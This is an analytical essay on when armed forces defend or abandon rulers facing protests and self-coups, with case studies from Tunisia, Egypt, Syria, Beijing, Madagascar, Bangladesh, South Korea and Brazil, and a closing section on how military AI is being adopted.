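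In *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, Barany (2013) sees no clear link between the size of a crowd and the likelihood that soldiers will open fire. He gives more weight to whether the protesters are peaceful and whether they include women, children and people of varied political views. Crowd size is also hard to treat as a cause, because crowds grow when people learn that the army won't shoot. On 13 January 2011, a video spread in Tunisia that showed soldiers refusing to fire and apparently shielding protesters from the police. The next day, more than 10,000 people gathered in central Tunis.

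Conscripts may be more reluctant to shoot than volunteers. A conscript army draws on the whole population, so its soldiers, unlike machines, are likely to have friends and relatives who sympathise with the protesters. Volunteers have chosen military life and tend to follow their commanders. Barany says virtually all the major rebellions of the twenty-first century fit this pattern. He lists successful revolts against conscript armies, such as those in Serbia in 2000 and Georgia in 2003, and failed ones against professional armies, such as the one in Burma in 2007.

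Two cases make the list less convincing. It leaves out Syria, which had conscription and whose army still fired on protesters, and it classes Iran's army in 2009 as professional, although Iran also has conscription. A ruler can keep conscripts he doubts in barracks and send units he trusts, so the makeup of those units may matter more than that of the whole army.

Ethnic, religious or family ties can bind commanders to a ruler. Bellin contrasts *institutionalised* armies, which promote on merit and have an identity separate from the regime, with *patrimonial* ones, in which commanders owe their posts to kinship, sect or political favour. Officers in an institutionalised army can imagine a career after the ruler has gone, while patrimonial officers expect to fall with him. In Bahrain, a largely Sunni army defended a Sunni king against mainly Shia protesters. Nepstad adds that soldiers from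 a subordinate group have strong moral reasons not to repress their own people, and that these may outweigh their fear of punishment.

Forces that counterbalance the regular army can protect a ruler from a coup, but they can also weaken the army's loyalty during an uprising. Soldiers who see a presidential guard or secret police get better pay and equipment have less reason to rescue the regime. Romania's army had such a rival in the secret police, the Securitate. In the revolution of December 1989, the army hesitated briefly and then joined the protesters.

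In *Defect or Defend* (2015), the political scientist Terence Lee argues that when a dictator in Asia concentrates power and plays officers off against one another, the officers who lose out have a reason to abandon him once protests begin. Lee uses this to explain the military defections in the Philippines in 1986 and Indonesia in 1998. Where institutions share power and rewards more widely among the elite, as in China and Burma, he expects officers to defend the regime.

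Finally, officers consider what the next government would do to them. An army that has tortured prisoners or profited from corruption may face trials if the protesters win. Chile's junta demanded immunity before it gave up power in 1990. Officers also guess who will win. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) argues that even badly treated troops will rarely defect if they think the regime can survive, and that they judge its strength partly by what foreign governments do.

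Nepstad and Barany disagree about how much foreign help mattered in Bahrain, where Saudi Arabia sent 1,000 troops and the United Arab Emirates 500 police. Nepstad thinks such reinforcements persuade soldiers that the regime will last. Barany thinks they probably made no difference to Bahrain's generals, who were already loyal. His view seems more plausible for the generals, since their ties to the king predated the protests. Nepstad's argument applies better to undecided soldiers, and Bahrain may have had few of them.

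### Two ways to be disloyal

Much of the research on the guardianship dilemma treats a coup as the main danger from a strong army. Paine argues that an army can also be disloyal by letting protesters or rebels bring the ruler down. A capable army is dangerous to a dictator mainly because it can often survive his fall intact. Its officers can expect the next government to need them, so they have little reason to fight for the current one, even if they would never attempt a coup.

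A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the reasoning. A general does better by defending the ruler if

r × V − k > s × W,

where r is the chance that repression works, V is the value of his position if the ruler survives, and k is the cost of killing fellow citizens. On the other side, s is the chance that the army survives a change of regime, and W is the value of his position afterwards. If he fights and loses, he gets nothing and still pays k. Let V be 10, W be 8 and k be 3.

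| Army and movement | r | s | Value of defending | Value of standing aside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable army, moderate movement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 | 6.4 | Stands aside |
| Weak army, moderate movement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.8 | Defends |
| Capable army, radical movement | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.8 | Defends |

A capable army would be better at repression, but it stands aside because it can expect to survive the ruler's fall. It becomes loyal only when a radical movement threatens to destroy it along with the rest of the elite. Paine therefore expects rulers to build competent armies only when they face such a movement.

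McMahon and Slantchev are more optimistic about rulers' prospects because they assume that whoever takes power still has to deal with the threat. That assumption is reasonable when the threat is a foreign invader. But a protest movement that wants only the president's resignation may stop being a threat once he leaves, so the army can end the crisis by abandoning him.

Paine's argument depends on the ruler being unable to pay enough for loyalty. If V rises from 10 to 11 in the example, defending is worth 6.9 and the capable army defends the ruler. But soldiers may not believe a frightened ruler's promise of future rewards, since he could break it once the protests end.

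It is also hard to tell in advance which movements are radical enough. A demand for free elections may seem moderate to an officer who would keep his job under any government, but ruinous to one who owes his post to the ruler's family. Rulers can also try to make a moderate movement look radical. Soldiers who fought for Gaddafi in 2011 said their officers had told them they were being sent to fight foreign-inspired terrorists.

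### Tunisia, Egypt and Syria in 2011

Bellin's and Barany's accounts of the three countries suggest this comparison:

| | Tunisia | Egypt | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protests** | Large, mostly peaceful | Large, mostly peaceful | Dispersed, peaceful at first |
| **Commanders' ties to the ruler** | Weak | Business links, but no shared family or sect | Many from his Alawite minority |
| **Position of the regular army** | Small budget, less favoured than the police | Rich, but losing influence to the police | Regime relied on all-Alawite units |
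| **Prospects under a new government** | Little to lose | Good chance of keeping its privileges | Alawite officers feared ruin |
| **Response** | Refused to save the ruler | Waited, then removed him | Fired, though many soldiers deserted |

In Tunisia, almost every factor made refusal likely. President Ben Ali had kept the army small and out of politics, and its officers disdained the corruption around him. According to Barany, General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, rejected an order to support the security forces and placed his men between those forces and the protesters. Some later researchers doubt that Ben Ali ever ordered the army to shoot. If he didn't, the refusal was less dramatic than the usual account suggests.

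The same army had obeyed when governments told it to restore order in 1978 and 1984, though its generals resented doing police work. Its professionalism alone therefore can't explain how it acted in 2011. The scale of the uprising, and the generals' low opinion of the regime by then, probably made the difference.

Egypt's army was harder to predict because it had gained so much from President Mubarak's rule. It ran businesses without state oversight and received $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, yet it did not defend him. Nepstad and Barany both cite the president's son Gamal as a reason. He was a businessman whom the generals despised and expected to succeed his father. Nepstad says Gamal threatened the army's assets, so its privileges were no longer safe even if the regime survived.

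For two and a half weeks the generals avoided taking sides. Some units detained and abused protesters, while on 31 January a spokesman promised that the military would not use force. On 2 February Mubarak's supporters attacked the crowds, which destroyed his remaining credibility. The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces took control on 10 February, and Mubarak resigned the next day.

Bellin says the armies of 2011 differed in their will to repress, not in their capacity. This distinction may be less clear in Egypt, where Barany thinks many officers and conscripts would probably have refused to fire even if their generals had ordered it. If the generals knew this, they may have decided not to give the order because they could not rely on their troops, which is a lack of capacity.

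According to Nepstad, Alawites made up 11 per cent of Syria's population but over 90 per cent of its security chiefs and military officers. Many Alawite officers expected no mercy if the uprising won. Most ordinary soldiers were Sunni, like most of the population, so President Bashar al-Assad relied on units such as the all-Alawite Fourth Brigade to put down the protests. Many other soldiers deserted, and some joined the rebels, but the units Assad relied on kept fighting.

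Paine's argument fits Syria if we judge the threat by what Alawite officers feared. The protesters' early actions support it less, since Barany describes the demonstrations the army crushed in Daraa in March 2011 as peaceful.

### General Xu's refusal in Beijing, 1989

Some refusals do not spread. In May 1989 the Chinese government decided to impose martial law on Beijing, where students had been leading mass protests for weeks. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. He reportedly thought the protests needed a political solution. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

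Xu Qinxian's superiors replaced him, and the 38th Group Army went to Beijing under other officers. On the night of 3 June 1989, its soldiers were among the troops who shot their way through the streets. The army killed hundreds of people, and possibly thousands.

The crowd was enormous and mostly peaceful, and many of the soldiers were conscripts, so Bellin's argument about social mobilisation would predict serious trouble for the army. Crowds did block the first troops on the roads into the city in May, and seven retired senior officers signed a letter against using the army. But the leadership had two weeks to replace Xu and bring in units from several other regions.

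Lee's explanation is that China's party institutions kept the military elite invested in the regime. Paine's explanation would be that the protests threatened the whole elite. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, told commanders afterwards that the protesters had aimed to overthrow the Communist Party. The students' main demands were more modest, but officers who shared Deng's view had reason to fear for their own futures.

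Xu's case also fits the idea that armies face a coordination problem. He refused privately and did not ask other commanders to join him, so few of them could have used his decision as a signal. When a refusal happens in front of cameras, as in Tunisia, every other unit learns of it, and replacing one general becomes less useful.

### Madagascar: from refusal to takeover

In Madagascar, protests against President Rajoelina began in late September 2025, and the United Nations said at least 22 people died in the first days of unrest. On 11 October, the elite CAPSAT unit joined the protests and urged other forces not to shoot. It took power three days later.

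CAPSAT was therefore disloyal in both of Paine's ways within a week, and its defection made the coup much safer. Plotters are rarely likely to succeed while the president commands a loyal army, but they may meet no resistance once other units have declined to fight and the president has fled.

The soldiers may have improvised because the government collapsed faster than they expected, or they may have used the protests as cover for a takeover they already wanted. CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so its officers knew what such a mutiny could achieve. The authorities had detained its leader, Colonel Randrianirina, in 2023 over an alleged plot. Both facts make a plan plausible but don't prove one. Messages between the officers from before 11 October would be better evidence.

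In Egypt, according to an account by Chenoweth that Nepstad quotes, senior officers asked opposition groups as early as February 2013 whether they would approve of the army ousting President Morsi. The army removed him in July after mass protests. Chenoweth concludes that this was closer to "a popularly backed coup" than to a defection caused by the protests.

Nepstad advises protesters to encourage soldiers to disobey rather than mutiny, and to be wary of working too closely with the army. Mutineers bring into politics the armed force that soldiers withhold by staying in barracks. But protesters have little control over whether soldiers stay in barracks or mutiny. In Tunisia, for example, General Ammar could probably have seized power but did not.

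Only a minority of mass protests seem to lead to a military coup. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, examined forty nonviolent protest campaigns against autocrats. The military repressed the protesters in nearly half of them and staged a coup in six. Coups generally led to a new dictator, while democracy was more likely when the military shifted its loyalty to the opposition.

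### How well do the theories predict new cases?

In *Armies and Revolutions*, Barany (2013) claims that an analyst who knows enough about a country can make "a highly educated guess" about how its army will respond. In a 2016 interview with the American radio station KGOU, he said the response "was indeed predictable if you were asking the right questions". But he reported in a 2011 article that American intelligence analysts were baffled by events in Tunisia, the most open of the six countries. The four cases he uses to illustrate his method in 2013 were all over by then, and he acknowledges the benefit of hindsight.

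Barany's method uses more than a dozen factors. Even twelve yes-or-no factors can combine in 4,096 ways, and the Arab uprisings provided only six cases. With so many factors, someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a few that explain it. Barany ranks the factors, with the army's internal cohesion first, but adds that the weight of each one depends on the country.

Bellin's explanation comes closer to a prediction, because she published it in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004), seven years before the uprisings. By her later summary, she had rated the security forces of Egypt and Tunisia as more institutionalised than those of Syria, Libya, Yemen and the Gulf monarchies. Egypt and Tunisia were also the two countries whose armies abandoned their rulers. This supports her theory, but the evidence is a handful of countries in one region. She had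 not expected protests on such a scale, and in 2012 she still thought Egypt's army could have defended its ruler.

Researchers also disagree about what the armies did. Nepstad says Syria's army split, while Springborg, in *Arab Militaries*, says it remained largely loyal despite widespread defections. He says the same of Libya's army, which Bellin and Barany describe as divided. Whether a theory fits these cases can therefore depend on whose description a researcher uses.

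Syria's later history is a harder test because these scholars wrote before it happened. Bellin warned that a wider uprising would force Assad to use his Sunni soldiers and put him in mortal danger. The uprising did spread and many soldiers left, but he stayed in power for more than a decade with help from Iran, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. In 2013 Barany expected the Alawite military elite to fight to the end. When rebels advanced in late November 2024, much of the army put up little resistance, and Assad fled within two weeks. The rebels' advance was an armed offensive, not a protest, but the army's response fits Nepstad's point about perceived strength. Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, so soldiers had good reason to think nobody would rescue the regime this time.

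Bangladesh in August 2024 is closer to the cases that these theories were meant to explain. Its army consists of volunteers, and its chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, was related by marriage to the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Both facts gave reason to expect loyalty. But the protests were huge, security forces had already killed hundreds of people, and the army refused to fire on the crowds marching on the capital. Hasina fled to India on 5 August. Bellin could explain the army's refusal by the size of the crowds, and Paine by the army's good prospects without Hasina. To predict the refusal, each would have had to say beforehand that this factor would matter more than the general's family ties and his volunteer troops.

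## When do armed forces help or block a leader who breaks the constitution?

Bangladesh's army would have had to shoot into enormous crowds to keep Sheikh Hasina in office in 2024. A leader who attempts a self-coup often asks much less of his soldiers, perhaps only that they lock the doors of parliament. He gives the order as their commander-in-chief and usually cites an article of the constitution.

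The usual problem of civilian control is preventing officers from disobeying the elected leader and breaking the constitution, as they do in a coup. But when a leader orders them to help him violate the constitution, they may break it by complying. Refusing is also dangerous, because it lets officers decide whether a president has exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Why armies back presidential power grabs

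In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Sharan Grewal (2024) argues that powerful, politicised armies stage most military coups, while weaker and apolitical armies tend to help presidents carry out self-coups.

One reason is self-interest. A president can win over a neglected army with a single ministry or a few promotions, because these are large gains for its officers. An army that already has most of the power and money has less to gain from him. The other reason is professionalism. Officers who have learned to stay out of politics may feel that refusing a president's order would itself be political. If so, Huntington's "politically sterile" officer corps would protect a country better against a military coup than against a president who breaks the constitution.

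Grewal lists France in 1851, Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021 among the self-coups that armies helped, and Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022 among those that failed when armies refused. Peru fits the theory badly. Its army had ruled from 1968 to 1980, so it should have been hard to recruit, yet it helped President Alberto Fujimori close congress in 1992 and refused to do the same for Pedro Castillo in 2022. An army's political history changes slowly, so it can't easily explain opposite decisions by the same army. The presidents' popularity may have mattered more, since Fujimori was popular and Castillo was not. In *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups*, Grewal sets out to test the theory on a new dataset covering many countries.

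### Tunisia, July 2021

On 25 July 2021 Tunisia's elected president, Kais Saied, dismissed the prime minister and froze parliament, and the army closed the parliament building. Saied invoked Article 80 of the constitution, which allowed exceptional measures in an emergency but required parliament to remain in session. The constitutional court that was supposed to rule on whether the emergency was real didn't exist, because the parties had never agreed on its judges (Democratic Erosion, 2022). On 22 September Saied gave himself the power to legislate by decree. Observers called the takeover a constitutional coup, a self-coup or a military-backed coup (MERIP, 2021).

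Both of Grewal's reasons apply in Tunisia. Before the takeover, Saied had appointed a military doctor as health minister, put the army in charge of the Covid-19 response and promoted senior officers to ranks that Tunisian officers had rarely held. *Coup in Tunisia* (2022) also suggests that the generals wanted a strong leader who would consolidate the army's gains from the previous decade. On professionalism, a Tunisian general told Grewal that saying "no, this is unconstitutional" would have been "intervention into the political arena".

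*A Paradox of Professionalism*, which draws on interviews with Tunisian officers in 2021 and 2022, adds a third reason. Earlier autocrats had kept the army at a distance, so its officers came from outside the elite and sympathised with Saied, who also presented himself as an outsider.

The evidence that the army acted from self-interest is stronger than the evidence that it acted from professionalism. Saied's favours to the army are on record from before July 2021, whereas the officers explained themselves afterwards, and their claim that they were only obeying orders flattered an institution that had benefited from the takeover. The same apolitical army had declined to save President Ben Ali in 2011, so its professionalism did not make it obey every president. Ben Ali faced a mass uprising, while Saied had considerable public support and needed the army only to guard a gate.

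Foreign governments did little to change the officers' calculation. The United States cut its military aid gradually and only by half, according to Grewal, and continued to certify the Tunisian army as apolitical and professional. Brookings' *Soldiers of democracy?* (2023) notes that military courts have since prosecuted dissidents.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition-controlled National Assembly of paralysing his government. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, and it allows the Assembly to demand that the president lift it. Courts have since found that Yoon sent troops and police to stop the Assembly from voting.

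The 707th Special Missions Group, an elite counter-terrorism unit, set out by helicopter. Its pilots needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. The helicopters arrived at 11:40 p.m., 54 minutes after the first request. Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building while lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances.

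Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun headed the Army Special Warfare Command, which included the 707th. A week later he told parliament that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the door and drag out the people inside, because the Assembly did not yet seem to have a quorum. Kwak asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting off the electricity. They told him this was not allowed, and he agreed to stop, according to Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*.

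JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports that Yoon told the Constitutional Court he had not given this order. The court found that he had. The field commanders also showed less restraint than Kwak's account suggests. A criminal court later found that Kim Hyun-tae, the commander of the 707th, had tried to get his men into the chamber and had the power switched off.

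A second force came from the Capital Defense Command. Its head, Lee Jin-woo, testified that Yoon had also told him to "break down the door and drag them out", according to Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*. Lee passed the order to Colonel Cho Seong-hyun.

Accounts of what Cho did next conflict. I-CONnect credits him with sensing that the order was wrong and telling troops to wait outside Yeouido, the island where the Assembly stands, and not cross Seogang Bridge. Prosecutors have since indicted him and say his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders", according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that they have evidence he told the units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. Cho may have prepared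 to carry out the order and then decided against it. The timing of his instructions would help show whether he did.

Other soldiers went to the National Election Commission, where they restricted access, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems. The Defense Counterintelligence Command formed teams to arrest 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders.

At about 1 a.m., the Assembly voted to end martial law, and the troops withdrew soon afterwards. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025). The Court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively.

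### The South Korean sentences

A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty, and the court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). The table lists the sentences that trial courts gave the defence minister, the most senior officers and two commanders who were at the Assembly for insurrection. It draws on Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) and *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026).

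| Defendant | Part in the events | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Planned the deployment with Yoon | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung, Defense Counterintelligence Command | Prepared in advance and ran the arrest teams | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defense Command | Sent troops and passed on the order to remove lawmakers | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho, Defense Intelligence Command | Sent troops to the Election Commission | 12 years |
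| Kim Hyun-tae, 707th Special Missions Group | Led the entry into the Assembly | 12 years |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | Issued the martial law decree | 10 years |
| Lee Sang-hyun, special forces brigade | Led troops to the Assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, Army Special Warfare Command | Sent troops to the Assembly, then halted them | 9 years |

Yoon also has a seven-year sentence for other crimes tied to martial law, which the Supreme Court upheld in July 2026 (Kapoor, *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*, 2026). In a third case, prosecutors accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, and gave Kim Yong-hyun 23 years and Yeo 10 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence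 to 23 years*, 2026).

The insurrection convictions depended on what each officer understood. The court that tried Yoon held that someone who knew nothing of the plan beforehand was still guilty if he recognised its purpose while taking part. Kim Young-eun reports in *김현태 전 단장, 계엄 가담 1심 징역 12년* that Kim Hyun-tae said he had only followed a superior's lawful orders, and that his judges treated this as a lack of remorse. The same judges acquitted Ko Dong-hee, an intelligence officer accused of leading agents into the Election Commission and taking employees' phones, because they doubted that he had meant to join a riot or subvert the constitution.

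Judges gave some commanders shorter sentences for showing restraint, but excused none of them. Choi (2026) reports in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* that the judges gave Lee Jin-woo credit for sending his men unarmed and Park credit for forbidding the use of tasers and blank rounds. Kwak got the shortest sentence of the five top commanders, mainly because he had cooperated with investigators from the start.

The facts that emerged at trial only partly fit Grewal's theory. Park matches Grewal's picture of a professional who obeys, since the judges found too little evidence that he had helped plan martial law before he became its commander that night. Yeo does not match it, because he had discussed the plan with Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun several times, and his notes listed the people to arrest. Yeo, Yoon and Kim had attended the same high school, so personal loyalty may explain more of Yeo's conduct than professional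 habit does.

A rough calculation shows how such sentences could affect the next officer who receives an order like this. Suppose he expects 12 years in prison for helping a self-coup that fails, as Kim Hyun-tae received, and five for refusing to help one that succeeds, which was General Xu Qinxian's sentence in Beijing. If he cares only about prison, he should refuse when

f × 12 > (1 − f) × 5,

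where f is the chance that the self-coup fails. Refusing is then safer if f is above 29 per cent. If nobody ever prosecuted the helpers, obeying would always be safer. The sentences give an officer less reason to stop halfway, because he may expect a long term in prison once his troops have landed at parliament.

### Brazil, 2022 and 2023

Yoon gave his commanders orders on the night he declared martial law, but President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil consulted his commanders in advance. Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The commanders of the army and air force, General Marco Antonio Freire Gomes and Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, told police that Bolsonaro then summoned them to discuss a possible coup to stay in power, according to JURIST's *Former Brazil military officials say former president Bolsonaro called meetings* (2024). Neither commander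 agreed to take part.

Baptista Júnior repeated this before the Supreme Court in 2025. He said the meetings had covered arresting Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who headed the electoral court, and that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered troops. According to WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, Freire Gomes was more guarded in court than he had been with the police, and the judge told him he must have misrepresented the truth on one of the two occasions. Al Jazeera's *Brazil's Bolsonaro testifies before Supreme Court over alleged coup plan* reports that Garnier denied offering troops.

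Bolsonaro admitted discussing exceptional measures with military leaders, including scenarios for overturning the election, but denied ever intending a coup, according to The Brazilian Report's *One step closer to Bolsonaro's coup trial*. Prosecutors also described a plan to arrest or assassinate Lula, his running mate and Moraes. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings and called on the army to intervene. Because Lula was already president, they were asking for an ordinary coup, which the army didn't carry out.

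On 11 September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro, Garnier and six others, including two former defence ministers, with one of its five judges dissenting. *Trial for the 2022–2023 Brazilian coup plot* lists Moraes as the author of the decision. He was also an alleged target of the plot, which has given Bolsonaro's supporters grounds to call the trial unfair. The court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months and Garnier to 24 years, and declared the convictions final that November. Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior appeared as witnesses and faced no charges.

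Grewal sees Brazil's army as politicised and so having few qualms about refusing a president. But the navy shares the army's political history, and if Baptista Júnior is right, its commander said yes to the president. Grewal also reports claims that American pressure was decisive in convincing the generals. If so, they acted out of self-interest, which could have swayed an apolitical army too.

### What stopped Yoon and Bolsonaro

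South Korean law gave the Assembly a quick and public way to say that martial law was over. Soldiers no longer had to interpret the constitution for themselves, and each could assume that the others had heard about the vote. But the law helped in 2024 because people acted on it. In 1952 the president had ignored a similar vote, as I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out.

Public opposition probably mattered a great deal in Seoul. Soldiers carried out much of what their commanders wanted at the Election Commission, where no crowd stood in the way, but at the Assembly they would have had to hurt people to go further. The comparison is imperfect because the units and their tasks differed. Opposition in the streets can't explain the outcome in Brazil, where the people camping outside army bases were demanding a coup.

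The division in Brazil's high command may have been enough by itself to stop a coup, because Garnier's sailors and marines could not have held the country against a much larger army. In South Korea, however, all five top commanders put their troops at Yoon's disposal, and the resistance came from colonels and their men.

The effect of individual choice is harder to measure. In South Korea, Colonel Kim Moon-sang's refusals delayed the helicopters by up to 54 minutes. Without that delay, the special forces would have reached the Assembly when fewer lawmakers and citizens were there. But the soldiers still had about 80 minutes between landing and the vote, so their restraint inside the building mattered at least as much as the delay. In Brazil, a different army commander might have changed the outcome on his own. Freire Gomes, the actual commander, had an easier decision than the Korean colonels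 because Bolsonaro was asking for his support and he had weeks to think about it.

### What the law tells a soldier to do

The law gives officers who disobey less protection than the Korean trials might suggest. In *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), Nohle describes the American rules and says many other countries have similar ones. Soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey "manifestly" unlawful ones. Courts presume that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys to challenge that presumption is protected only if the order was clearly unlawful.

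Soldiers may also consider only some of the law when deciding whether to obey. Nohle, a legal adviser on the law of war, sorts the limits on a government's use of force by the values they protect. The ban on aggression protects peace. Rules that require a collective decision, such as a vote in the legislature, protect democracy. Other rules, such as the ban on murdering prisoners, protect human dignity. A soldier can generally refuse an order that clearly violates the rules protecting human dignity, but not on the ground that the president failed to get Congress's required approval.

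One case she cites is that of Michael New, an American army medic who refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, arguing that the deployment was illegal. A court martial gave him a bad-conduct discharge, and the appeal courts upheld it.

In most democracies, an order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber would probably count as clearly unlawful, but an order to fly to parliament and secure the building might not, since a president can have good reasons to protect it. A self-coup can therefore begin with orders that look lawful, and the troops may be inside by the time the purpose is obvious. Colonel Kim Moon-sang avoided this problem by asking what the flight was for and withholding permission until somebody told him, which didn't require him to decide whether the order was constitutional.

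### Should soldiers have a wider right to refuse?

Nohle wants the law to let soldiers refuse any order that they "honestly and reasonably believe" is beyond the legal powers of the person giving it. Courts would then decide whether the refusal was justified. Her examples are mostly military operations abroad, such as the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026, but she also mentions troop deployments in American cities. The right would also cover an order to close a legislature.

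Nohle argues that obedience serves democracy only while commanders respect the conditions the public has set in law, and that an army that is effective at doing something illegal doesn't benefit society. International law has also held soldiers responsible for their own crimes since the Nuremberg trials, without giving them a matching right to refuse. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that robots can't tell legal orders from illegal ones, and Nohle takes this as a sign that people value a soldier's judgment. She replies to those who fear disorder that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and that people tend to obey too readily even when no law compels them.

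The main objection is that a wider right to refuse orders would politicise the ranks. Lawyers disagree about how far a president's powers extend, and soldiers would probably find the reading that suits their party more reasonable. In a disputed election, a battalion might split over which candidate's orders to refuse. Soldiers could also refuse to enforce a court ruling or protect an unpopular minority by claiming that the order exceeded the president's authority. Nohle's evidence that people tend to obey is less reassuring here, because it comes from situations where no political movement was urging them to disobey.

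Her proposal guards against this by requiring the belief to be reasonable as well as honest, and by having a judge review it afterwards. The right also protects only refusal, so it would not allow soldiers to arrest a president they thought had broken the law. But the review may take months, and a refusal by enough units can settle a crisis in hours. Nohle's case is strongest for orders to act against a legislature or a court. Wrongly refusing such an order usually leaves the existing institutions in place, while wrongly obeying it may remove the people who could correct the mistake.

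Grewal, by contrast, thinks officers can't be expected to assess the legality of every order. He wants defence ministries to have independent legal offices, and armies and parliaments to have a way to refer an order to a court. An officer could then question an order without appearing to take sides. But courts can be too slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on martial law four months after it had ended, while the Assembly took two and a half hours to vote on it. Tunisia's officers had no constitutional court to ask, and they had closed the parliament themselves.

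## How does military AI change officers' interests, habits and supervision?

In Seoul, people planned the move against parliament, passed on the orders and flew the helicopters, so several of them had a chance to ask questions or hold back. AI now does part of the planning and analysis in some armed forces, although people still command and fight. No published study appears to have measured whether this makes coups more or less likely. Such a study would still be difficult, because large-scale use is recent and there are only a few coup attempts a year. Claims about AI's effect are therefore based mostly on research into armies without it, a few exercises and the history of how one air force adopted drones.

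### What armed forces use in 2026

Military AI falls into three broad groups. Analysis and planning software sorts information and drafts options, and officers decide what to do with them. In supervised weapons, software finds a target or guides an attack, but a person approves the attack or can stop it. Systems in the third group, including autonomous weapons, act with little human input.

Analysis and planning is by far the most widespread use of military AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial chatbots. It had 80,000 users that month and 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In one week in September, more than 2 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million staff used it (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Its version of ChatGPT handles unclassified work such as planning, logistics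 and administration (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). Staff have also set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, according to the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO 2026). All these figures come from officials who promote the platform, and they don't measure how much staff rely on it.

The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, combines planning with the supervised use of weapons. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other data on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the forces that could strike them. An officer can order the strike from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war on Iran, which began in February 2026. Klare's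 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Ukraine trains targeting software on data from its battlefields (cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*).

There is much less public evidence of weapons that act with little human input. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) gives the example of Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship that tracks submarines under sparse remote supervision and was recently moved from prototype status to fleet control. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

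### Which officers gain and which lose

Uncrewed aircraft offer the longest record of how an armed service responds to machines that do its members' jobs. When the Predator drone first flew in combat, from Albania in 1995, the pilots came from the US Army, Navy and Marines, and the Air Force sent none, according to War Room, an Army War College publication. A year later the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, pushed to take the lead on uncrewed aircraft from the Navy. His officers' reluctance looks like a defence of the pilot's status, but his push suggests that a service may want to control a technology many of its members dislike to keep a rival service from getting the money and the mission.

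Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs* disputes the familiar story that the Air Force neglected drones to protect pilots' jobs. It shows that the service had run extensive drone programmes since the 1950s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished*. Ehrhard was an adviser to the Air Force's chief of staff, so he was not neutral, but spending is harder to dispute than attitudes. The two accounts can both be true, because a service can fund drones when it needs them and still give the best careers to people who fly. HistoryNet describes short bursts of progress driven by war and rivalry between the services, followed by neglect and occasional hostility.

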